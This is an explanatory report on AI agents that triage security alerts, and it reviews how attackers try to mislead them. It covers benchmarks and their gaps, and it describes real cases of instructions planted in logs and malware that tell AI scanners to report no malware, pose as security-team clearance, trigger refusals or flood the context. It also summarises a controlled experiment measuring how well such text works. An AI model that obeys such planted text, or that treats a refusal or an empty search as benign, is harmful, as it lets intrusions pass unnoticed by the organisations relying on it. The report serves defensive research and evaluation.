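# Testing whether AI security agents can detect attacks built to evade them

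## AI security agents and how attackers try to get past them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions and responds to those it finds. It works from telemetry, the records that web servers, laptops, firewalls, login systems and cloud services produce. The team gathers these records in one searchable store, called a SIEM (security information and event management system), and runs detection rules over them. A record that matches a rule raises an alert. An analyst triages the alert, either closing it or passing it up for a closer look. If the attack is real, the team isolates affected machines, locks stolen accounts and works out what else the intruder accessed. Many teams also hunt for threats by searching old records for intruders that no rule detected.

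Most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit MITRE. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. In many of the other alerts, the rule has correctly spotted an unusual pattern, but the pattern is normal for that company, which someone has to check.

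Vendors now sell AI security agents. These are AI systems, usually large language models with tools, that examine security evidence and return a verdict or a response. Some read logs and alerts, while others read files or software packages. Google's agent had investigated over 5 million alerts by June 2026 and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, according to company figures that Google executives Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) report in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*.

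### One alert, from log line to verdict

Suppose an intruder asks a company's public web server for a file that exists only on sites with a certain vulnerable WordPress plug-in. This site doesn't have the plug-in, so the server returns an error and logs the time, the address the request came from, the path requested, the error code, and the "user agent", a short text in which a browser normally identifies itself. The server supplies the time and the error code, but the details of the request come from the intruder, who can put any text in the user agent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, user agents, request contents, domain-name lookups and attempted usernames among the fields an outsider can write this way, without a password or access to the internal network.

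The line triggers a rule that detects web-server errors. Attacks often show up this way. In the test set that Tsegai and colleagues drew from four days of recorded network activity, one such rule produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts.

The agent first collects the alert record. Google's agent waits five minutes by default so that late-arriving events can be matched up, then makes a first assessment. If it classes the alert as low risk, the investigation ends there, as Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* explains. In the case of the web request, nearly all the information the agent has at this point is text the intruder wrote.

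Log searches return a lot of text, and a language model can take in only so much at once (its context), so the results are then cut down. In the agent that Tsegai and colleagues built, ordinary software strips each search result down to the fields an investigation needs. The model that plans the investigation then sees the newest result in full and earlier ones as short summaries. The intruder can't choose what gets cut but has some influence over the number and length of the records, and if a detail drops out of a summary, the model no longer sees it when planning its next search.

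The model then receives the developer's instructions, the alert and the search results as one stretch of text, and writes out its reasoning about what the evidence suggests and what to look up next. The intruder has no access to the instructions, but the intruder's own words appear a few lines below them, in the alert or search results.

Most alerts need more data, so the agent looks up other alerts from the same host, other activity from the same address, whether threat-intelligence services list the address as hostile, and which program started which. The attacker can influence these searches in a way that is easy to overlook, since the search terms often come from the alert, and the alert takes them from the attacker's own request. Tsegai and colleagues describe a case in which nobody was trying to exploit this. An attacker had swept a server for hidden directories by requesting one path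 after another, and the agent searched for the path in its alert. That path occurred only once in the sweep, so the search returned only the alert the agent already had, and the agent dismissed a real attack.

Finally, the agent gives a verdict, normally with an explanation and a level of confidence. A malicious verdict brings people in. For example, the security software company Elastic instructs its agent to first confirm the threat by checking the suspicious file against an outside malware service and searching the logs, and only then to find the engineer on call, open a case and start a chat channel. A benign verdict closes the alert, and quite possibly nobody looks at it again. If an agent grades on a scale, the intruder may also benefit from a downgrade, which is a change to a less severe verdict that is still not benign, such as from malicious to suspicious.

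### Why words in a log can steer the verdict

A signature scanner, the older kind of detector, compares a file or a log line with stored patterns of known attacks. An attacker can evade it by changing the bytes that match those patterns. Adding a sentence that claims the file is harmless doesn't help, because the scanner only compares the sentence's bytes with the same patterns.

A language model can mistake data for instructions because both arrive through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem in databases. For years, attackers typed database commands into web forms and databases ran them. Programmers eventually fixed this by sending commands and user input separately, so that the database can't confuse the two. That fix doesn't work for a language model, which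 takes in a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. The model has to infer which tokens are instructions and which are data.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no direct access to an AI system writes text that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV for the recruiter's software to read. Pandey and Bhujang argue that logs are more convenient for attackers than CVs because the attacker doesn't have to get anyone to open anything. Servers log requests by design, and one request can contain both the attack and the text meant to excuse it.

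This has worked on a real product. Researchers at the security firm Tenable put text into the user-agent field of a request to a Google Cloud service, which they could send without logging in. When a customer asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's helper for cloud administrators, to summarise the log entry, the assistant processed the planted text and displayed a link to a phishing page, according to Tenable's *The Trifecta*. Google has since patched the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*. Cloud Assist is a general helper and the demonstration didn't involve hiding an intrusion, but the text passed from request to log to model, as in the running case. *LogJack* (2026) covers planted text in cloud logs for eight models from seven providers.

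Keeping attacker-written fields away from the model would be self-defeating for a SOC, because those fields are the evidence. Tsegai and colleagues tell their agents that the contents of the request are often the only signal in scanning and other one-step events. Without the requested path, neither a person nor a model could tell that the WordPress request was a probe. Blocking known phrases also offers little protection, since an attacker can reword without limit. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and recommends hard limits on what the system around it can do. Such limits are useful for an agent that can delete files or send money, but they help less with triage, where an agent can do damage just by wrongly answering "benign", and its job requires it to be able to give that answer.

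### Four routes past the agent

Planted instructions are only one way to get a wrong verdict. Attackers have four broad routes:

1. Tell the model what to conclude, or stop it from reading. The planted text gives an order, claims an authority it doesn't have, or tries to make the model refuse or abandon the analysis.
2. Give it a false explanation. Nothing in the evidence issues an order. It just offers an innocent account of the suspicious behaviour, and the model accepts the account.
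3. Hide where it does not look. The harmful part sits in a file, a log or a stretch of time that the agent never examines, or that drops out when the evidence is cut to size.
4. Resemble normal activity. The agent reads everything relevant, and what it reads looks like an ordinary working day.

Malware authors already plant text that does nothing when the program runs and is there only for an AI analyst to read, as Fetterman documents in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026). Hiding and blending in are much older techniques, and they work on human analysts too.

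Attackers may also need less effort to evade these agents than one would hope. Tsegai and colleagues tested five standard ways of organising an agent, all on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the agent's searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of real attacks. With ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching, the figure was 98.6%, against 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Empty searches are weak evidence that activity is harmless, but the agents treated them as strong evidence. These are correlations, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to judge. Still, an intruder who keeps the surrounding records thin could exploit the agents' tendency to dismiss attacks when they find nothing.

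Some attacks blend in so well that an agent cannot identify them from the log line alone. Three of the 225 attack alerts were based on log lines identical to harmless ones except for the timestamp and a process number, and the improved agent that Tsegai and colleagues later designed missed all three. To detect such an attack, an agent has to find a difference elsewhere in the records, if there is one.

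### Counting hits, misses and evasions

The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of attacks that a detector flags. In the same study, the best of the five standard approaches flagged 134 of the 225 attack alerts, a detection rate of 59.6%, while the improved agent flagged 218, or 96.9%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. The improved agent's published scores imply that it flagged about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. Neither rate means much alone. For example, an agent that flags everything detects every attack. These results are all for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The study also tested the improved design on five open-weight models, of which Qwen3.5 9B did about as well as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B caught almost nothing, but it did not test the design on any of the leading commercial models of 2026.

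An evasion attack is an attack altered so that the detector misses it while it still does its harm. The evasion rate is the share of attacks the detector caught in their original form but misses once the attacker has altered them. Suppose attackers alter the 134 attacks that the best standard approach caught, and it now misses 67 of them. The evasion rate is 67 out of 134, or 50%. Not all papers use this measure. Pandey and Bhujang, who tested only OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini, report a "suppression rate", the share of all malicious log entries that the model labels benign, including any it would have missed without the attacker's changes. In the example above, the suppression rate would count the 67 plus the 91 attacks missed originally, giving 158 out of 225, or 70%. That is 20 points higher than the evasion rate for the same agent and the same attacks.

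How the attacks in a test were produced matters even more than how they are counted. A static test uses attacks fixed before anyone chose or built the detector. Tsegai and colleagues' study uses static attacks. Its alerts come from recordings that date from 2022 or earlier, so whoever staged the attacks could not have designed them to evade a GPT-4.1 agent. In an adaptive test, someone designs or revises the attacks against the particular detector under test. A description of an adaptive test has to state the feedback (what the attacker learns after each attempt) and the query budget (how many attempts the attacker gets). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns AI agents that browse the web, allows up to ten rounds, and the attacker may see the defence's explanations.

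Allowing ten rounds helps the attacker more than it might seem. If a detector misses 5 of 100 attacks in a static test, and the attacker gets ten varied attempts at each, every one with an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%. Roughly 40 of the 100 attacks would then get through, even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures. Real attempts won't be independent, though, and failed ones leave records that defenders can notice. Someone probing a web server from outside also usually never sees the agent's verdict, but an attacker who can get hold of a similar agent can practise on that one first. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), used adaptive attacks to break such defences and concluded that nobody should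 regard a defence as robust if the only evidence for it is a static benchmark.

A lot of the published evidence for security agents falls short of a decent static test. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent, running on a local Mistral model, that had no misses or false alarms, but on only six synthetic alerts. Google cites 5 million alerts for its agent, but TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* points out that the company gave no false-positive rate. Neither figure comes from a test against an opponent trying to get past the agent, so neither shows how well the agent would do against one.

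## What current benchmarks of AI defenders measure

Researchers and vendors have also built larger tests called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule for comparing models. They range from multiple-choice questions to open-ended hunts through a hundred thousand log records, and a model that does well on one can do very badly on another. The main benchmarks are all static, and the people who made their attacks weren't trying to fool a language model.

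### A hunt through raw Windows logs

Models do worst at threat hunting. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested this on raw Windows event logs in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*. All three work for Simbian, a vendor of AI agents for SOCs. They started from public logs that people had recorded while carrying out 106 known attack procedures. A simulator combines the recordings into campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names of users and machines, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a recording it saw in training.

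In one hunt, the agent receives a threat briefing and a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. Between 1% and 5% of the records are malicious, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks*. The agent starts without an alert and isn't told how many records are malicious. It searches the database with SQL queries. The limit is 50 queries per hunt, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

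Suppose the intruder has stolen passwords from LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The agent might first search for every program that opened LSASS. The results could include the company's antivirus software as well as the intruder's tool, so the agent would then look up what started each program and what that program did next. The agent has to submit the exact timestamp of each malicious record, and gets no credit for explaining that LSASS is a common target. The scoring software compares the timestamps with an answer key. Simbian derived the key from Sigma rules, detection rules in an open format that works across different log systems.

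The score is the detection rate, which is the share of malicious records the model detects. To pass, a model needs at least 50% on every tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose, such as stealing credentials or moving to another machine. Chona and colleagues regard this as the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised.

No model passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics. None of GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 50% on any tactic. Opus 4.6 also came first when Simbian ran a wider set of 11 models. According to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, that set included Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2. There don't seem to be any public scores for models released since.

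In its press release, Simbian gives a much higher figure for the same model, saying that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. This is not the share of all malicious events that the model found. Both figures can be right if a few noisy techniques produce most of the malicious records, because an agent could then do reasonably well on the quieter tactics and still miss nearly all of the records.

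The 3.8% is also weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks. According to The Indian Express, Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events in an average run and reported 113 of them, or about 71%. If those 113 were around 4% of the total, a campaign contains roughly 2,500 to 3,000 malicious events, and the agent never saw about 94% of them. The newspaper also reports that agents see only ten records at a time. Fifty queries would then show at most 500 records, so even if every record were malicious, the agent would see no more than a fifth of the malicious events, unless it wrote queries that pack many timestamps into one row.

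So the benchmark mostly measures how well models search. Black Hat MEA, citing Simbian's own account, notes that some models also stopped with queries left because they assessed the hunt as complete. The triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested behaved similarly, dismissing attacks when their searches returned nothing.

Simbian has a commercial interest in the result. It ran the models in a simple ReAct loop and argues that they need better software around them, which it sells. The company says it reaches 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but the press release gives no test set or false-positive rate. Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are rare, because if 5% of cases are attacks, an agent that calls everything benign is 95% accurate.

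### Investigations that begin with a known attack

Scores are far higher when the agent has a lead to follow. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight multi-stage attacks in a fictional company's Microsoft cloud account. They modelled the attacks on real ones, including a ransomware campaign and an email fraud. Most of the team works at Microsoft, which sells the security products that produced the logs, so this too is partly a vendor's benchmark.

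Microsoft's software had already raised alerts about the attacks. Wu and colleagues built a graph that links each alert to the accounts, machines, addresses and files it mentions. For each question, they pick two alerts from the same attack. The question gives the first alert and two items linked to it as background, and the answer is an item linked to the second alert. For example, the agent might be told about a suspicious login and asked to name the server that the intruder's malware later contacted. It would search the account's activity, find the infected machine, and trace the malware and then the server from there. The method produced 7,542 questions, of which the team uses 589 for testing.

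A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains a finding from an intermediate step. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4 points, the step before that is worth 0.16, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the one after it. The average reward is therefore not the share of questions answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. The older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored 0.338 and 0.293, so models have improved quickly on this benchmark. The published table includes no models from later generations than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

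The agent in ExCyTIn-Bench never has to decide whether an attack happened, because every question is about a real attack and has an answer. The agent can also search the alert tables, which contain the output of Microsoft's own detectors. *CT0* (2026) includes an adapted version without the alert and incident tables, in which the configurations labelled "S2" got between 5 and 14 of 84 questions right. They had six queries per question and no partial credit, so these results can't be compared with the 0.606, and the effect of removing the alerts remains unclear.

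Another vendor's benchmark has the same gap. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes agent tests in which Elastic seeds one synthetic intrusion into a live system and gives each model 21 prompts about it. The software records every tool call, and an answer gets at most 6 out of 10 if the model didn't make the tool calls it needed. This is a good rule, since it penalises a model that reports the result of a malware scan it never ran. But the intrusion is never a false alarm, so a model that called everything malicious would get the verdict right every time. The suspicious file even has the fingerprint of a standard test file that antivirus engines flag by design.

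A few of the prompts are slightly misleading. In one, the analyst asks whether the activity is a real threat or a false positive, and the model still has to investigate. The misleading hint is in the analyst's question, but an attacker would have to put it in the evidence.

Elastic also excludes errors and time-outs from its quality score and reports them separately. That makes sense when comparing models, but in an evasion test it would hide successful attacks. An attacker who makes the model crash or refuse has stopped the investigation, so such runs should count as misses unless the system passes them to a person. GreyNoise, a vendor that records attacks on internet-facing systems, publishes refusal rates in its AI Cyber Index, launched in November 2026. The index covers 46 models and 145 problems that involve detecting malicious network traffic and files or reconstructing attacks.

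### Harmless activity and false alarms

A test needs harmless cases to show whether a model flags everything as suspicious. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) present AuditBench, which has 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. They ran 25 of the scenarios on Windows and Linux machines and took the other 26 from a large public set of logs released by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The harmless activity they staged includes installing software, managing files and browsing the web.

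The test has four tasks. In one, the model judges whether an alert is a real attack. In the others, it has to look in the logs for a method of keeping access to the machine (persistence), a connection that gives control of another machine (lateral movement), or the theft of data (exfiltration). The test gives the model a stretch of log lines around the relevant events, so it doesn't have to search a large database. For most tasks, the scoring checks the verdict and details such as the time of the event and which file the intruder took. It also counts false positives.

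The five frontier models in the study did well at detecting data theft, and several had high detection rates with few false alarms. On the other tasks, they often reported harmless activity as attacks. Their explanations suggest that odd names and large volumes of activity triggered these false alarms. Anand and colleagues also found that larger models weren't always better and that the same prompt change could help one model and hurt another, so they advise against using the benchmark as a simple ranking.

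This looks like the opposite of what Tsegai and colleagues found, since their agents dismissed too many real attacks. The difference in set-up probably explains much of the contrast. A model that is given the relevant lines has plenty of material that could look suspicious, while an agent that has to search for them often finds nothing and treats that as a sign that nothing is wrong. If this is right, a single agent could make both mistakes, depending on how much its searches return.

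The overreaction can be mistaken for robustness to evasion, because an agent that flags nearly everything will also flag nearly every disguised attack. It is also unclear whether a model that reacts to odd names has understood the attack, and an attacker can often choose the names.

Fifteen harmless scenarios can reveal that a model badly overreacts, but they are too few to show that its false-positive rate is low. A model that raised no false alarms could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a security operations center with 20,000 harmless alerts a day would get about 3,600 false alarms daily.

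### Rule writing, reading comprehension and a ransomware exercise

Other benchmarks cover SOC work in which the agent doesn't judge individual alerts. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* tests whether an agent can do detection engineering, which means turning a description of a known attack into working detection rules. The agent reads a report about an attack, explores log data, tries out queries in KQL (the query language of Microsoft's log tools) and then writes the rules. An attacker can start from the same report to find ways around a rule, but that would test the rule rather than the agent.

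CyberSOCEval, which Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released in 2025, is a set of multiple-choice questions about malware and threat-intelligence reports. A good score shows that a model can interpret a report it is given. The results of the Windows hunts suggest that interpreting reports is the easier part of a defender's job.

The most ambitious design so far has no published scores. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose SOC-bench, a reconstruction of the ransomware attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. It has five tasks:

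- detecting the campaign early
- examining the file systems
- working out what data the intruders took
- identifying the attackers and their methods
- recommending how to contain the attack

These tasks are much closer to a real incident than answering questions about one. They depend on one another, and the agents get no hints about how. In the early-detection task, the agents must say at each stage, for example every 30 minutes, whether the suspicious activity is isolated or part of a campaign, and cite specific log entries as evidence. Alerts arrive late, some are false, and some of the logs are missing.

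SOC-bench also uses only an attack that has already happened, following the first of Cai and colleagues' five principles, and it excludes all operations by the attacking side. The attack it uses, on Colonial Pipeline, took place in 2021, when the intruders had no reason to plant text for a language model. A high score would show that AI agents could have handled that incident, but not that they could handle the next ransomware group, which will know that such agents exist.

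### How the tests compare

Five of these benchmarks involve investigating an attack, and their treatment of harmless cases varies more than their treatment of attackers.

| Benchmark | Harmless cases? | False alarms counted? | Attacks made to evade the AI? | Does the attacker respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Defense Benchmark, by Chona and colleagues (vendor) | Most log records, but with an attack in every campaign | Not in the pass mark | No | No |
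| ExCyTIn-Bench, by Wu and colleagues (partly vendor) | Only as background activity | No | No | No |
| Agent tests by Elastic (vendor) | No, the one intrusion is real | No harmless case to get wrong | No | No |
| AuditBench, by Anand and colleagues | 15 of 51 scenarios | Yes | No | No |
| SOC-bench, by Cai and colleagues (design only) | False alerts and isolated anomalies | Yes, as wrong answers about the scale of the attack | No | No |

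Adding evasive attacks to these benchmarks would take more than new logs, because some of the answer keys depend on conventional detectors. In ExCyTIn-Bench, every question comes from alerts that Microsoft's software raised, so an attack step that triggers no alert can't become a question. The Cyber Defense Benchmark has a similar problem because its key comes from Sigma rules. If an attacker altered a step so that no rule matched it, the step could drop out of the key, and an agent that found it anyway might get no credit. Tests built this way leave out the attacks that conventional detectors miss, which are the ones a SOC most needs an AI agent to catch.

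Anand and colleagues avoided this in the scenarios they staged themselves. They wrote down each step of the attack and when they carried it out, then built the answer key from those notes. This method would work just as well for a disguised attack. For the alert-triage task, however, they chose techniques that clearly indicated a compromise, so that nobody could dispute the labels. This keeps scoring clean but excludes attacks that could pass for ordinary administration.

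### What a score on ordinary attacks establishes

A low score shows that an agent isn't robust, because an attacker has no need to alter an attack that the agent already misses. On this basis, none of the models Simbian tested is ready to hunt alone in a simple loop with 50 queries. A product with better search tools might do better, but it would need its own test.

An agent's detection rate on ordinary attacks is only an upper limit on its detection rate against evasive ones. Let D be the detection rate on ordinary attacks and E the evasion rate, meaning the share of detected attacks that get through once the attacker modifies them. If the attacker leaves alone the attacks that already get through, the detection rate falls to D × (1 − E). An ordinary test measures D and gives no information about E. The improved agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed detected 96.9% of ordinary attacks,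 so its detection rate against evasive attacks could be anything from 0 to 96.9%.

The ranking of two agents can also reverse when attacks are built to evade them. If one agent detects 97% of ordinary attacks with an evasion rate of 60%, and another detects 80% with an evasion rate of 10%, the first detects about 39% of evasive attacks and the second 72%. A buyer who looked only at the ordinary scores would choose the agent that is worse at detecting evasive attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) is about adding cost to the score, which helps a buyer decide what a detection rate is worth but doesn't measure the evasion rate.

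Ordinary attacks still belong in an evasion test, because the evasion rate counts only attacks that the agent caught in their original form. If the agent catches very few, there is little to measure. In the Windows hunts, the 113 events that Opus 4.6 reported per run were probably among the easier to find, so an evasion rate based on them might not apply to quieter attacks.

No published research yet measures how well the same strong agent detects both ordinary attacks and attacks built to evade it. The benchmarks test fairly recent models but include no evasive attacks. Pandey and Bhujang did test planted text in logs, but only on gpt-4o-mini, which ranked fourth from last among the 19 models in Wu and colleagues' table, with an average reward of 0.192. The evasion rate for Claude Opus 4.5, which topped that table, has to be tested directly, because a stronger model might recognize the planted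 text as a trick or might follow it more competently. In ranges where one AI system attacks while another defends, the attacker can respond to the defender but isn't necessarily trying to mislead the defender's model.

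## Instructions planted in logs and malware

Malware authors have been planting text aimed at AI analysts since at least early 2025. They put it in a comment or an unused string, where an automated scanner will pass it to a language model with the rest of the file. The author may want to dictate the model's verdict, make the model refuse the analysis, or fill its context so that it never reaches the harmful code. An agent that resists one of these attacks can still fail against another, so a test has to cover all three.

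Most evidence from real malware shows only what the attacker intended. Researchers can find planted text by searching files, but to learn whether it worked, they need access to the victim's scanner or a test of their own. Few have published results from either.

### Dictating the verdict

One example is a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, that imitated a popular tool for checking code. The security firm Koi Security found a string in it containing a message to scanners that the code is legitimate. The program never uses the string. A user uploaded the package in February 2024, and it had 18,988 downloads by December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The downloads don't show that the string helped, because nobody knows how many of the developers who downloaded the package used an AI scanner.

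Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample whose author named it Skynet. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines. The program looked unfinished, partly because it printed the data it stole instead of sending it anywhere. Its code contained an instruction for AI models to drop their earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the planted instruction and carried on with the analysis. The test covered only one clumsy instruction and two models, and Check Point expected later attempts to be better.

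Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco's threat-research group Talos, has tracked some of those later attempts in 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos hunts for such malware with CAIRN, an open-source tool that searches file metadata for traces of AI use without downloading or running the malware (Help Net Security, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, 2026). Because the samples were found by searching for this kind of text, they don't show how common planted text is in malware generally, and a search like this could miss unfamiliar wording.

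The oldest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. A two-line comment at the top labels the script for AI tools as a harmless arithmetic program, although it contains no such arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors, some simple scripts and others fairly advanced. According to Help Net Security, Talos also traced one evasion text to an instructor in red teaming (staging attacks to test an organisation's defences) and found it in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed criminal use.

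All this copying is poor evidence that the technique works, because pasting in two lines of text takes almost no effort, and whoever does it probably never finds out whether a model read them.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and the typical technique presumably did worse. The summary of Fetterman's post doesn't include the models' names, the number of runs or a definition of steering, so the figure can't be compared directly with an evasion rate. A steered run might have ended in a clean verdict, a refusal or a downgrade.

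Fetterman reasonably calls the results inconsistent, but an attacker may not need consistency. If the text takes no effort to add, a one-in-three chance of misleading the scanner makes it worth including, unless the text itself reveals that the file is malicious.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect planted text because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. Koi Security's scanner flagged the npm package because of its planted string. The argument works well for text that attackers copy word for word. It is weaker for new wording, because the scanner then has to distinguish a planted sentence from an ordinary comment. Harmless files can also contain the same words. Fetterman's own post reproduces the FRUITSHELL comment in full, so a scanner that flags every file containing that comment would flag the post.

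### Provoking a refusal

*GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a decoy request for weapons instructions, which commercial models normally refuse to give. The group apparently hoped that the scanner's model would refuse to continue before it examined the code below, which installs a program for delivering more malware. ESET found the script and named the technique GuardBreaker.

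ESET's account establishes the intent behind the comment but does not report that it stopped any scanner. The intent fits UAC-0099's habits. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether the victim's machine was running well-known analysis tools.

A different piece of malware provides better evidence that attackers can evade detection by provoking refusals. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), of the software security company JFrog, tested a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file opened with text on a subject that AI safety systems block, followed by the disguised malicious code. Cohen gave the file to several models through their chatbots, through the programming interfaces (APIs) that scanners use, inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine.

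Every Claude set-up blocked analysis of the file. Gemini blocked it over the API, but its chatbot detected the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

Cohen attributes the difference to guardrails, separate safety layers that monitor a model's input and output. In the blocked cases, he could see the model begin to describe the suspicious code and even the planted text before the guardrail replaced the answer with a refusal. If he is right, a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem, because the model had already recognised the attack. A result for "Gemini" would also be too vague to be useful. A test has to use the same interface and safety settings as the product.

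The experiment was small. Cohen gives no model versions or number of runs, and warns that results will change as vendors adjust their guardrails. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer versions. Cohen also reports no control run on the same file with the planted text removed. Without one, it is unclear whether the planted text caused every block, because guardrails also screen for malware and some of the set-ups might have blocked the file anyway.

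A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanner treats a missing answer as "nothing found". ESET advises companies to find out what happens when their scanner refuses or can't finish, to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks, and not to let one model decide alone, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026).

Older detectors help here because they don't refuse to analyse a file. Schneier (2026) notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that signature rules and behavioural checks still work on such files, and that the trick mainly threatens naive systems that rely on a language model first. In the Shai-Hulud case, Cohen lists several warning signs that a scanner could find without a model, such as a script that runs automatically on installation in a package that supposedly contains only type definitions.

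Sending every refusal to a person could help attackers. ESET suggests that they could steer agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay. An attacker who can easily trigger refusals could also lengthen the analysts' queue.

### Filling the context

In another npm package, the main file repeats a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code begins. ESET describes this as an attempt to exhaust the model's context. Socket, a company that scans software packages, says the package also contains prompt injection and comments meant to trigger safety rules. Both accounts describe what the attacker was trying to do, but neither reports that a scanner missed the malware as a result.

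Malware authors have long padded files to make them slower to inspect, and a single program can exceed 40 GB, according to Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026). When a file is too long for a language model's context, the surrounding software has to cut or split it, or the request fails. If the software keeps only the beginning, the model may judge the file without receiving its harmful part.

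Context flooding could therefore make an agent miss malware even if the agent ignores every planted instruction. But it is probably the easiest of the three approaches to stop, at least in its crude form, because ordinary software can find a phrase that occurs thousands of times and remove the repeats before the file reaches the model.

A test should record which parts of the file reached the model, because the verdict alone doesn't show why the model missed an attack. If the malicious code never reached the model, the developer needs to fix the software that prepares the file. If the code reached the model and the model still called the file benign, the problem is the model's judgement or the instructions it received.

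### A controlled experiment with logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang tested which kinds of text planted in logs work best and how much defences help, which the malware cases don't show. Their attacker knows that a language model will read the logs, but doesn't know the model's instructions. The model receives log entries and writes an answer. It can't search for more evidence or take any action.

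They generated 200 log entries for each task from templates, of which 120 were malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious entries included database attacks, attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and data hidden in domain-name lookups. Software then added planted text to every malicious entry, in one randomly chosen field that an attacker could control. There were four kinds of text:

- override commands, which tell the model to disregard its instructions
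- false claims of authority, which pretend that someone senior in the security team has cleared the entry
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log entry and a finished verdict
- commands that look like encoded text

Pandey and Bhujang had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini label entries, summarise them, and recommend a response. They tested all four kinds of text on each of these three tasks, with no defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 48 conditions.

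Override commands did not change the classification of any of the 120 malicious entries, with or without defences, and neither did encoded-looking commands. Without defences, false claims of authority got the model to label 82 of the 120 entries (68%) benign, and forged structure did so for 17%. Downgrades stayed below 8% in every classification condition, so when planted text worked, the model usually labelled the entry benign rather than just downgrading it.

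Pandey and Bhujang suggest that override commands failed because they are a well-known target of safety training. This seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The study didn't test malicious entries without planted text, so it doesn't directly show how many attacks the model would have missed anyway. But the model caught all 120 entries that contained an override command, so it would probably have caught them without the command too, unless the command itself made them look suspicious. If so, the 68% is close to an evasion rate.

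Summaries were even more vulnerable than labels. With no defence, forged structure spoiled 96% of them and false authority spoiled 49%. A summary counted as spoiled if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or ended with a benign judgement that the log contradicted. Summaries can go wrong in more ways than labels can. For example, a summary can mention a request, leave out the attack inside it and still read like a normal report.

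According to the paper, almost none of these spoiled summaries contained an explicit benign label, so a monitor that looks only for such labels would miss nearly all of them. The scoring here is a little unclear, because the paper's own example of a successful attack is a summary saying that the entry "has been classified as benign", and the paper doesn't explain how its software recognised an omitted attack. The 96% therefore deserves more caution than the results for labels. Still, the encoded-looking commands spoiled no summaries, so the scoring didn't count every summary as spoiled.

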